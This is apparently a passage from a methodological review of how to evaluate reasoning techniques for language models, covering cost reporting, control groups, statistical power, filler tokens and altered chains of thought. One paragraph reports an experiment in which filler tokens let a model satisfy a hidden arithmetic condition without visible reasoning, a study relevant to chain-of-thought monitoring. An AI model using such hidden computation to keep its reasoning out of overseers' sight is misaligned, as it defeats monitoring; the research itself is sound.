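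Even recorded costs can be wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated the costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. The software had recorded exactly twice the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and the correct cost in 46. The error depended on the model's provider and the agent software, so it also distorted relative costs. The maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but had not corrected the figures by early November 2026.

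### Curves instead of single points

A comparison at one compute budget can't show whether the result would hold at another. Singhi and colleagues found that voting was better than their verifier on small budgets but worse on large ones, partly because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Plotting accuracy against compute for both techniques shows where one overtakes the other, and makes it harder to report only the budget that flatters a favoured technique.

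Wang and colleagues drew such curves for seven reasoning techniques in 2024, up to about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Their debates had six agents and three rounds, for a total of 18 calls. The debate and the vote had the same curve for the first six calls, because both consisted only of independent answers up to that point. The curves separated when the agents started reading one another's answers. The debate looked worse by tokens than by calls because the agents had more text to reread in each later round. A single score after 18 calls would not have shown where the difference arose.

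In the same year, Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against monetary cost on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They tested three published agents that debug their programs, reflect on errors or search among alternatives. One simple baseline, warming, tried again whenever a program failed the example tests, up to five times, gradually raising the temperature. The agents also used these tests, so the baseline had no extra information. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more.

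Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the benefits of reflection and debugging were unproven on this benchmark, but said the methods might help on harder problems. They argued that researchers have to control for cost even if they care only about the ideas, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" can raise accuracy.

They summarised such plots with a Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no alternative beats on both accuracy and cost. Their version also includes mixtures of systems. Suppose one system scores 60% for one cent per question and another scores 70% for three cents. Sending a random half of the questions to each gives an average of 65% for two cents. A new technique that costs two cents therefore has to score more than 65% to be useful.

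More reasoning effort may not raise accuracy at all. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, raised the reasoning effort of four models and found equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The choice of measure also changed which models were on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but only one when they counted monetary cost. Liu's audit makes the leaderboard's exact positions and some of its accuracy scores uncertain. On an airline customer-service benchmark, one type of agent often ended conversations without triggering grading, so about half of its attempts counted as failures without being checked. Grading them raised its accuracy from 30% to 43% on the tasks that involved the database.

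Cost reporting has improved since then, but unevenly. *AstaBench* (2025), a test suite for scientific research agents, calculates every cost from one frozen price list, so later price changes don't affect the comparison. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) gives separate frontiers for cost and waiting time. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents, reports the score and recorded cost of every evaluation. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line, lacks detailed cost records for each run. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) says that evaluations of extra computation still implicitly treat it as free. It proposes a score that subtracts a penalty for compute, but the result depends on the size of penalty the analyst chooses, whereas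 a curve of score against compute leaves that choice to the reader.

### The comparison groups

Comparing the curves for the full technique and for voting shows which is the better use of a budget. Identifying which part of the technique is responsible for any gain requires at least two more comparison groups, illustrated here for self-critique.

| Group | What the model does | What comparing it with the full technique tests |
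|---|---|---|
| Full technique | Writes a draft, criticises it and revises it | |
| Unstructured use of the same budget | Writes as many independent drafts as the budget allows, then takes a vote | Whether critique is a better use of the budget |
| Sham component | Writes a draft, reads an equally long critique of an unrelated draft, then revises | Whether the content of the critique matters |
| Component removed | Writes a draft, then revises it without a critique | What the critique adds, including its extra compute |

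One quick answer is also worth including, since it shows how much there is to explain. The last three groups answer different questions, so one cannot replace another. The gain from adding the critique splits into two parts:

$$\text{full} - \text{removed} = (\text{full} - \text{sham}) + (\text{sham} - \text{removed})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the critique's content and the second is the effect of the extra text. To test whether the critique helps more than other uses of the same tokens, the version without it should use the saved tokens for something else, such as more drafts.

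A sham can lower accuracy, which would make the real component look better than it is. Tran and Kiela corrupted Qwen3-30B's reasoning in different ways before it answered. Adding 30 irrelevant sentences hardly changed its accuracy (25.6%, compared with 26.0% for the intact text), but replacing 70% of the tokens with random ones lowered it to 20.0%. Researchers can detect this kind of damage by comparing the sham with the version that lacks the component.

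Wang and colleagues ran something close to a sham test of Tree of Thoughts, a technique in which a model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the best. The task was to combine four numbers into 24 using arithmetic. When random choices replaced the model's ratings, accuracy fell steeply. Random choices use no compute, so the two versions did not use equal compute. But the ratings can affect the answer only by determining which steps survive, so the fall is good evidence that the ratings contained useful information. The benefit of better ratings was less certain. With GPT-4 proposing the steps, accuracy was 72% when the cheaper GPT-3.5 rated them and 76% when GPT-4 did, a difference of four puzzles out of 100. Using GPT-4 for the ratings raised the cost from $33.53 to $159.87.

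The group without structure should use the best simple alternative available, whether that is a vote, one longer chain of thought or retrying against a test. If there are several, the experimenter should choose among them using questions that are not in the final test, since the highest of several scores on that test will partly reflect luck. Every group should also have the same outside information. Yang and colleagues show how much this matters when a technique has to select an answer. They saved three programs for each combination of coding problem and model, then applied different selection rules to the same programs. When the model that wrote the programs chose among them, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most public example tests gave 453 correct submissions and did not require a model as judge.

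Their data also show how a software failure can make a structure seem harmful. The model acting as judge often returned no usable choice, and the system then submitted nothing. On average, this made the technique 8.6 percentage points worse than answering once. When the system instead submitted the first available program in such cases, the technique was 3.6 points better than answering once, with exactly the same compute. Experimenters should therefore check how often each step fails before concluding that the structure is harmful.

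### When structure and compute need each other

Running the technique and a plain baseline at both a small and a large budget gives four groups. The following scores are invented:

| | Short | Long | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Structured | 61% | 75% | +14 |
| Gain from structure | +1 | +7 | |

The usual comparison, between the plain short answer and the structured long one, shows a gain of 15 points. Compute alone adds 8 points and structure alone adds 1, which makes 9. The other 6 points appear only when both are present, and statisticians call this an interaction:

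$$75 - 68 - 61 + 60 = 6$$

There is no single correct way to divide those 6 points. Counting compute first credits 8 points to compute and 7 to structure, while counting structure first credits 1 point to structure and 14 to compute. Structure's share of the total can therefore be anywhere from 7% to 47% from the same data. Structure would look nearly useless in an experiment that used only the short budget, but valuable in one that used only the long budget.

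Interactions are also harder to measure because the estimate combines the random error of four scores instead of two. If each group gets different questions, detecting an interaction takes about twice as many questions per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Scores close to 100% can also distort the estimate, because a group with almost no errors left cannot improve much.

### How many questions a test needs

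Many of the differences at issue are only a few points. Suppose two systems each answer a separate set of n questions, with accuracy close to p, and the true difference between them is δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

At 70% accuracy, detecting a two-point difference requires about 8,200 questions per group. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a four-point difference requires about 2,100.

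Giving both systems the same questions is much more efficient. Questions that both get right or both get wrong then say nothing about which is better, and only the disagreements count. If one system is right and the other wrong on a fraction q of the questions, the requirement is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times q}{\delta^2}$$

If two systems disagree on 10% of the questions, meaning that exactly one of them is right, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy takes about 2,000 questions. Disagreement can be higher in practice. On 1,175 questions from the MuSiQue benchmark, Tran and Kiela found that the single model and the sequential agents disagreed in this way on 13% of questions with Qwen3-30B and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those rates, detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,600 and 3,300 questions, respectively.

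Many tests are far smaller. Wang and colleagues used 100 questions from each benchmark. If two methods disagree on 10% to 17% of those questions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy only when that difference is at least about 9 to 11 points. Small differences on any one benchmark or model therefore mean little, and the paper's conclusions rest mainly on a similar pattern across several of them.

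Running many comparisons also makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance. In Yang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems when it gave one answer and 52 when it chose among three. The 52 included all of the original 46. If the two methods were equally good, the six disagreements would all favor the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. That looks significant in a single comparison, but Yang and colleagues made 44, and about two would fall below 5% by chance even if no technique had any effect. The result was no longer significant after they corrected for this.

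A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that two techniques are equal. Suppose that on 100 questions a technique corrects ten of the baseline's errors and makes eight new ones. The estimated gain is two points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +10, so the technique might be useless or very useful. Yang and colleagues got 186 correct submissions when a model chose among mathematics answers and 182 when they used voting, and they stated that this did not establish that the two methods were equivalent.

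Showing that structure adds nothing takes more data than detecting a benefit. To show equivalence, an experimenter has to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. If the range is two points either way, the techniques are truly equal and they disagree on 10% of questions, the experimenter needs about 2,600 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

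### Can the two be separated at all?

One might object that this approach wrongly treats structure and compute as separable. A model needs something to do with extra compute. If telling it to criticise its draft or argue with another agent gives it that useful work, then there is no such thing as "the same compute without the structure".

Tran and Kiela's Gemini results give this objection some support. Raising the ceiling barely lengthened the visible reasoning. They then told Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify ambiguities in the question, propose at least two interpretations and choose one before answering. At a requested budget of 10,000, reported thinking tokens rose from 1,687 to 3,000 and visible tokens from about 359 to 479. The instruction made the model use compute that it had left unused when only the ceiling was raised. Anthropic's engineers similarly valued their multi-agent research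 tool mainly as a way to spend enough tokens.

The objection does rule out some conclusions. If a model improves only when it has both structure and a larger budget, it makes no sense to say that either one caused 60% of the gain. But the same two-by-two comparison would show this, because it tests each factor without the other, and the entire gain would appear as an interaction.

The objection also doesn't show that a particular structure is necessary. Tran and Kiela's instruction asked for more reasoning and also suggested a strategy, looking for ambiguities. A model told to write just as much about something else might have improved equally, which would mean that it needed only a prompt to keep writing, whatever the strategy. On most questions with short answers, a model can also use a larger budget more simply, by generating more independent answers and taking a vote. Voting is itself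 a minimal structure, so comparing it with debate tests two ways of organising the same compute, rather than structure against no structure. That is enough to find out whether debate's more elaborate structure is worth using.

Structure is hardest to separate from extra compute where repeated sampling is not available. A vote needs answers that can match exactly, which essays rarely do. Some tasks also can't be repeated. Yang and colleagues tested agents that operated everyday apps or a command line. Each action changed the environment, so an agent could not discard a bad attempt and try again. They had the agent draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that one. On such tasks, every way of using the extra compute involves some planning or review, so experimenters can compare one structure with another but have no neutral baseline.

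## Can tokens that say nothing improve an answer?

Experimenters replace the written steps in a chain of thought with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to test whether the extra computation alone improves answers. The models they tested in 2022 and 2023 gained nothing from filler. Several newer models do gain from it, though usually much less than from written reasoning.

### Parallel and serial computation

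A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes every token through a fixed stack of layers, about 60 in DeepSeek V3. Each layer processes a token using what the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward along the text, but not back down. A result that first appears in layer 40 is available only to the 20 or so layers above it.

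Adding a row of dots lets the model do more computation in parallel, because it processes each dot through all 60 layers and can work on a different part of the question at each dot. But dots don't add layers, so they don't lengthen the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the last. Writing down an intermediate result does lengthen it, because the result becomes a token that can go through all 60 layers again. A dot also starts at the first layer, but it is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result.

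Suppose one arithmetic operation takes 15 layers. A 60-layer model can then do four operations in a row before it answers. If it writes 100 dots first, it can do many more operations side by side (parallel computation), but still only four in a row (serial computation). If it instead writes down its results as it goes, it can do hundreds in a row.

Complexity theory makes this limit more precise. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate does something simple, such as checking whether most of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with enough filler, which they call padding, can solve exactly the problems in TC0. In their construction,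 each padding token handles one combination of input positions, so covering every combination of k positions in an input of length n takes n^k padding tokens. The proof assumes a slightly idealised form of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that such results are robust to changes in assumptions like this one.

A problem called 3SUM suits filler well because pairs of inputs can be checked in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used a version in which the model gets a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The strings 15, 27 and 78 qualify, because 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 and 5 + 7 + 8 = 20. A list of 12 strings contains 66 pairs. Each dot can add up one pair, and a later layer can check whether the list contains a third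 string that brings the total to zero.

Working out the final order of five cups after a long list of shuffles is a serial problem, since each shuffle rearranges the order the earlier ones left. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that this problem lies outside TC0. If so, no practical amount of filler would let a transformer solve it for lists of every length. A long enough chain of thought would work, because the model could write down the order after each shuffle.

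These theorems don't predict what a particular model will do. They concern inputs that can grow without limit, so a short serial problem may still fit within a model's layers. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### The early tests

Wei and colleagues tested three altered versions of the prompt in their original work on chain-of-thought. In the first, the model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. In the second, it wrote only the equation. In the third, it answered before giving its reasoning, so the answer could not depend on the reasoning. This version tested whether the worked examples helped only by prompting the model to use relevant knowledge. The table gives results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on three sets of math word problems.

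| What the model wrote | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why chain-of-thought works. But the dots matched only the length of the equation for each problem, which may be a dozen characters, while the reasoning runs to several sentences. The dots therefore supplied much less computation than the reasoning did. The equation is a fairer comparison, and it beat the dots by 6.5 points on ASDiv and 8.8 on MAWPS, which is good evidence that its content mattered. On GSM8K, the hardest of the three sets, neither helped. Wei and colleagues suggest that those problems are too complicated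 for the model to turn directly into an equation.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) solved the problem of length in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, then replaced the reasoning with groups of three dots, adding five groups at a time up to the token length of the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice benchmarks and fell slightly on two.

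Most of these benchmarks were a weak test of filler, because written reasoning hardly helped on them either. Written reasoning raised accuracy by more than five points only on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where it went from 28% to 43%. Filler reproduced none of that gain, so extra tokens alone were not enough for this model.

That left open whether transformers can't use filler or just hadn't learned to. Pfau and colleagues trained small models (four layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch on 3SUM. The models reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed on the longer lists without them, even after five times as many training steps. On a second task, which required matching pairs of disguised inputs, accuracy with filler was 94%.

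But the models learned to use the dots only when their training data also included written solutions that listed the sum of every pair, a method the models could carry out in parallel across the dots. When each step in the written solutions depended on earlier results, as steps in human reasoning usually do, the models did not learn to use filler effectively. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they did not rule it out for larger ones.

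### Newer models gain without special training

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) reported that several recent models benefited from filler without being trained to use it. The main test used 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. The prompt included ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number, and Greenblatt began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it could not reason in writing first. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems without filler and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a million such tests.

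The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text. More filler helped up to a point. Accuracy was 49.0% with counting to 30, 51.5% with counting to 1,000, and 50.2% with counting to 3,000. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%.

Other models gained less or nothing. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 showed no significant improvement from filler on either set of problems. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 46.1% to 53.3% on competition mathematics, but fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on the arithmetic. Dots do help Opus 4.5, so the early failures with dots probably had more to do with the models than with the choice of dots, although the benchmarks also differed. A recent model may still be unable to use filler.

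Repeating the problem helped about as much as filler did. When the prompt contained the competition problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved 51.2%. Repetition also helped some models that gained little from filler. Qwen3-235B rose from 31.6% to 35.8% with repetition but only to 32.7% with counting, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

Repeating the prompt isn't a pure test of extra computation, however, because it also changes which information is available at each token. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so if a prompt lists the answer options before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, compared repetition with an ordinary prompt in 70 combinations of model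 and benchmark. Repetition was significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. They used a lenient threshold for significance, but if repetition had no effect, they should have seen only about seven significant differences, split between improvements and declines.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompts with periods to match the length of the repeated version. This did not improve performance, so the gain in their models came from the second copy's content, not the added length. The gain was largest on tasks designed to show the effect. On one, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition significantly improved results in only five of 28 tests and significantly worsened them in one. Leviathan and colleagues note that written reasoning often begins by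 restating the question anyway.

### What the model computes over the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports the largest gains from filler. It tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems with known intermediate values. One type asked for a fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Another was a small system of equations. A prompt might set bec to 50 and cad to 2 × bec − 21, among other variables, and ask for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to find 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, without writing any of the first three.

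| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter in the name of a city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter in the name of a city or element | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

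The equations are a serial task, because each operation needs the result of the one before. But DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the problems without filler, so four operations are few enough to fit within the model's layers. The doubling is therefore compatible with the theory. Filler made the model more reliable at a chain of steps it could already complete, but the result doesn't suggest that filler would let it complete a much longer one.

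On the task with one fact, Brauer and colleagues got similar gains from dots, counting and the alphabet. Scrambled numbers or letters gave about ten points less, though still more than no filler. Filler placed before the question instead of after it did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks. This comparison keeps the extra tokens the same, but the model can't use filler to work on a question that comes later.

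They used the logit lens to see what the model was computing. This method converts the network's internal state at a given layer and position into the token the model would rate most likely if it stopped there. In sums of two facts, the first number was easiest to read over the early dots and the second over later ones. Their sum appeared in the upper layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

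In equation problems that DeepSeek V3 solved, the middle value (79 in the example) was among the five strongest numbers read from the filler 95% of the time. When Brauer and colleagues looked for the same value in the readout from a different problem, they found it 1.3% of the time. When the model wrote out its reasoning on this task, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the results appeared in order from lower to higher layers, as they did without filler, but were spread over many positions. We would expect this if dots add room but not depth, although the comparison rests on average patterns from one model and one task.

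A readout shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues took the data the model had stored for 100 dots in one equation problem and inserted them into its run on another problem with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. Over 409 such pairs, the first problem's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 among the model's possible next tokens. The model's actual answer changed in 35% of cases and became the first problem's answer in 6%.

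So what the model stores at the dots influences its answer, though a transplant more often spoils the answer than replaces it. The effect is also concentrated in certain positions. In sums of two facts with 53 filler positions, transplanting only the 12 where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting them all, and the other 41 had little effect.

### How much of the gain from reasoning does filler reproduce?

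Dividing the gain from filler by the gain from written reasoning on the same task gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement extra tokens alone can explain. With 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems, 45.4 points more than when it answered immediately. Filler raised the score by 5.8 points, or 13% of the gain from reasoning. Counting to 300 takes far fewer than 12,000 tokens, so the two conditions did not use equal compute. But the score stopped rising well before the filler reached its greatest length, so longer filler would probably not close the gap.

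On the equation problems, written reasoning could at most bring a model to a perfect score. DeepSeek V3 started 69 points short of that, and filler raised its score by 30 points, so filler reproduced at least 43% of the gain that written reasoning would bring.

| Model and task | No filler | Filler | Written reasoning | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, GSM8K | 6.5% | 6.4% | 14.3% | None |
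| 175-billion-parameter assistant, AQuA | 28% | No gain | 43% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition mathematics | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% | 13% |
| Kimi K2, equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | At most 100% | At least 22% |
| DeepSeek V3, one fact plus a number | 54% | 72% | At most 100% | At least 39% |
| DeepSeek V3, equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | At most 100% | At least 43% |

Filler provides a larger share of the benefit of written reasoning on the short problems, where a model can nearly reach the answer in one pass. Brauer and colleagues chose those problems because their steps were easy to identify, so they are not typical of what people ask models to do. On the competition problems, which are more varied, most of the benefit came from something that filler doesn't provide.

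Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with 17 types of filler on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code. The largest gain was 13 points, and filler did not match written reasoning. In one experiment, however, filler allowed Opus 4.5 to satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition while solving its main task just as accurately. The exercise was artificial, and they do not claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in practice.

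### Is filler a clean placebo?

A clean placebo would add computation and change nothing else, but filler might also act as a cue. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", which might have encouraged a more careful answer. A reader raised this objection, and Greenblatt tested it on Opus 4.5.

| What the prompt said | Filler present? | Accuracy |
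|---|---|---|
| Nothing about filler | No | 45.2% |
| Filler will give extra space | Yes | 51.1% |
| Nothing about filler | Yes | 50.4% |
| Distractor tokens will follow | Yes | 51.1% |
| Filler will give extra space | No | 45.8% |

Telling the model to expect filler without supplying any had almost no effect, while supplying filler without explaining it gave nearly the full gain. This largely rules out the prompt's wording as the cause, at least for this model and these problems.

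Unfamiliar input is a more serious problem, because it can hide a real benefit. Models rarely see hundreds of dots between a question and its answer in training, and Lanham and colleagues suggested this might explain the slight drops they saw. Baherwani and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they gave Qwen3.5-397B lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler. Its accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to nearly zero, and the model had abandoned the required answer format and begun to write at length. Even an unchanged score could combine a benefit from the extra computation with an equal loss from the unfamiliar input.

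The choice of filler can also determine the result. With no solved examples in the prompt, random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication. With ten examples, the same fillers made it better, and other types that had helped without examples made it worse. An experimenter who tried only one filler and one prompt could have concluded either that filler helps or that it hurts.

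Filler can also help for reasons unrelated to working on the question. Baherwani and colleagues altered Qwen3-235B so that the filler tokens could not attend to any earlier tokens. On multiplication without examples, the gain from filler remained. The filler could not have processed the question, so they suggest that it may have changed how the model distributes its attention or keeps track of positions. Brauer and colleagues found the opposite when they put filler before the question. A gain from filler therefore isn't proof of useful computation, and each new combination of model and task needs a similar control.

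A chain of thought also lets the model build on its own results over many passes through the layers. An equally long row of dots doesn't, and neither would better filler. If written reasoning gives better answers than filler, the reason could be the content of the steps or the serial computation they allow. These are hard to separate in an ordinary transformer, because a token can carry a result back to the bottom layer only if it depends on that result. Corrupted reasoning text may still carry some results forward.

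Merrill and Sabharwal also analysed looped transformers, which send their internal states through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. With padding and enough loops, such a model can solve problems that probably lie outside TC0, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. It gets the extra depth without writing intermediate steps, so comparing it with a model that writes them could separate the effect of the written content from that of the extra depth.

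## Does what a chain of thought says matter, or only its length?

Replacing a chain of thought with filler removes everything it says. Experimenters can also keep ordinary-looking reasoning and change only its content or its length. Putting wrong steps in a prompt's worked examples tests what a model takes from those examples. Putting them in training data tests whether the model needs valid reasoning to learn from. Editing the reasoning as the model writes it tests whether its answer depends on that text. These tests can give different results for the same model, because a model shown bad examples may still write good steps of its own.

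### Wrong steps in the prompt's examples

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the worked examples from the original chain-of-thought experiments. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps add 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtract 35 to get 39. The invalid steps calculate that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, add 35 to get 45, then subtract an unexplained 6 to get 39, so they reach the same answer without justifying it. The table shows how an early version of InstructGPT did on 800 math word problems from GSM8K.

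| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Steps with their parts in shuffled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues reported that prompts with invalid steps kept over 80% of the performance of prompts with valid ones. That figure includes what the model could do without any steps. Valid steps added 33 points to that baseline, and invalid steps added 24, or 73% as much. The nine-point difference is too large to be chance. Only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer on 196 problems, and it was the valid one on 134 of them.

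When the model answered correctly after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were nearly always valid, so this result does not show that a model can reach an answer by reasoning through wrong steps. The model could already reason to some extent, and the examples mainly showed it how to write relevant steps in a sensible order. Length alone can't explain the gain, because the model did worse with unrelated steps than with no steps at all.

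Later models depended even less on the examples. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid steps in the examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even valid examples can harm models that reason at length without them. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that copied a trick from a worked example about splitting digits into two groups with similar sums, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22.

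### Wrong steps in the training data

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, so the models couldn't rely on reasoning learned earlier. The chain of thought was a log of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal.

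One model trained only on mazes and their solution paths. A second trained on the same data with the correct log before each path. For a third, each log came from a different maze, but the path was still correct for the original maze. The swapped logs make a good sham component because they have the same format and average length as the correct ones but contain no information about the maze being solved. Each model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes.

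Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model already pretrained on ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes with the logs written in English. The table gives the share of mazes each model solved.

| Model and training text | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small model, correct log | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
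| Small model, swapped log | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct log | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped log | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Small models trained on swapped logs did about as well on familiar mazes as those trained on correct logs, and better on caves. When the training mazes were of a more irregular type, the swapped-log model scored 89.1% on mazes of that type, compared with 56.2% for the correct-log model, and 95.4% on caves, compared with 62.1%. A second training run gave a similar pattern. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the swapped-log model in the table to 99.5% on familiar mazes and the correct-log model to 89.6%.

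So the small models didn't need a log that matched the maze. It is less clear why they needed a log at all, because the experiment didn't test filler of the same length. Either the extra tokens or practice at writing about mazes could have helped. Swapped logs may have had an advantage over correct ones simply because they were easier to imitate. Across the test sets, 36% of the logs written by the correct-log model in the table contained malformed lines, compared with 10% for the swapped-log model.

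The result does not carry over to Qwen3-8B. Training on swapped logs raised its accuracy on familiar mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%, but training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped logs added nothing. Correct logs added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues describe Qwen's results as largely consistent with those of the small models because of the rise to 98.0%. They note that Qwen may have been exposed to maze problems before, which would explain why it needed so little help.

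Other researchers fine-tuned existing models on reasoning in ordinary language. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) sorted 48,000 solutions to 3,000 math problems by whether the final answer was right, then trained models on each group separately. Training on the wrong solutions gave most of the benefit of training on the right ones, including on science and coding tests. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), model-written solutions with wrong answers were better training material than correct solutions written by people, apparently because the model-written ones were closer to how the trained model already wrote.

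But a solution with a wrong final answer may contain mostly sound steps, so these results are stronger evidence about answers than about reasoning. *EntroCoT* (2026) instead filters out solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. This raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.71%, which suggests that the steps matter. Differences in the amount of training text can also confound these comparisons. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions gave 50.0% accuracy on a 30-problem contest, compared with 43.3% for training on only the 421 correct ones. That is a difference of two problems, and the larger set also included many more long solutions. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a better design, which varies the correctness of the steps and of the answer separately.

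### Edits to the model's own reasoning

To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it, experimenters have to change that reasoning while the model is working. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight models at five points in their correct reasoning. They inserted text such as a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, then let the model continue. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts.

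The text may still have mattered. The models still had all the earlier steps and often wrote extra ones to repair the damage, which in some settings more than tripled the length of their reasoning. They had also already solved every one of these problems. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes similar robustness to redundancy, meaning that when one important step is missing, a model can usually recover its result from the others.

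When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning while preserving its meaning, accuracy fell. The rewording removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then wrote less. The wording of a chain of thought can therefore affect how much checking comes next, but the drop in accuracy in this experiment could be due to the missing phrases, the reduced length, or both.

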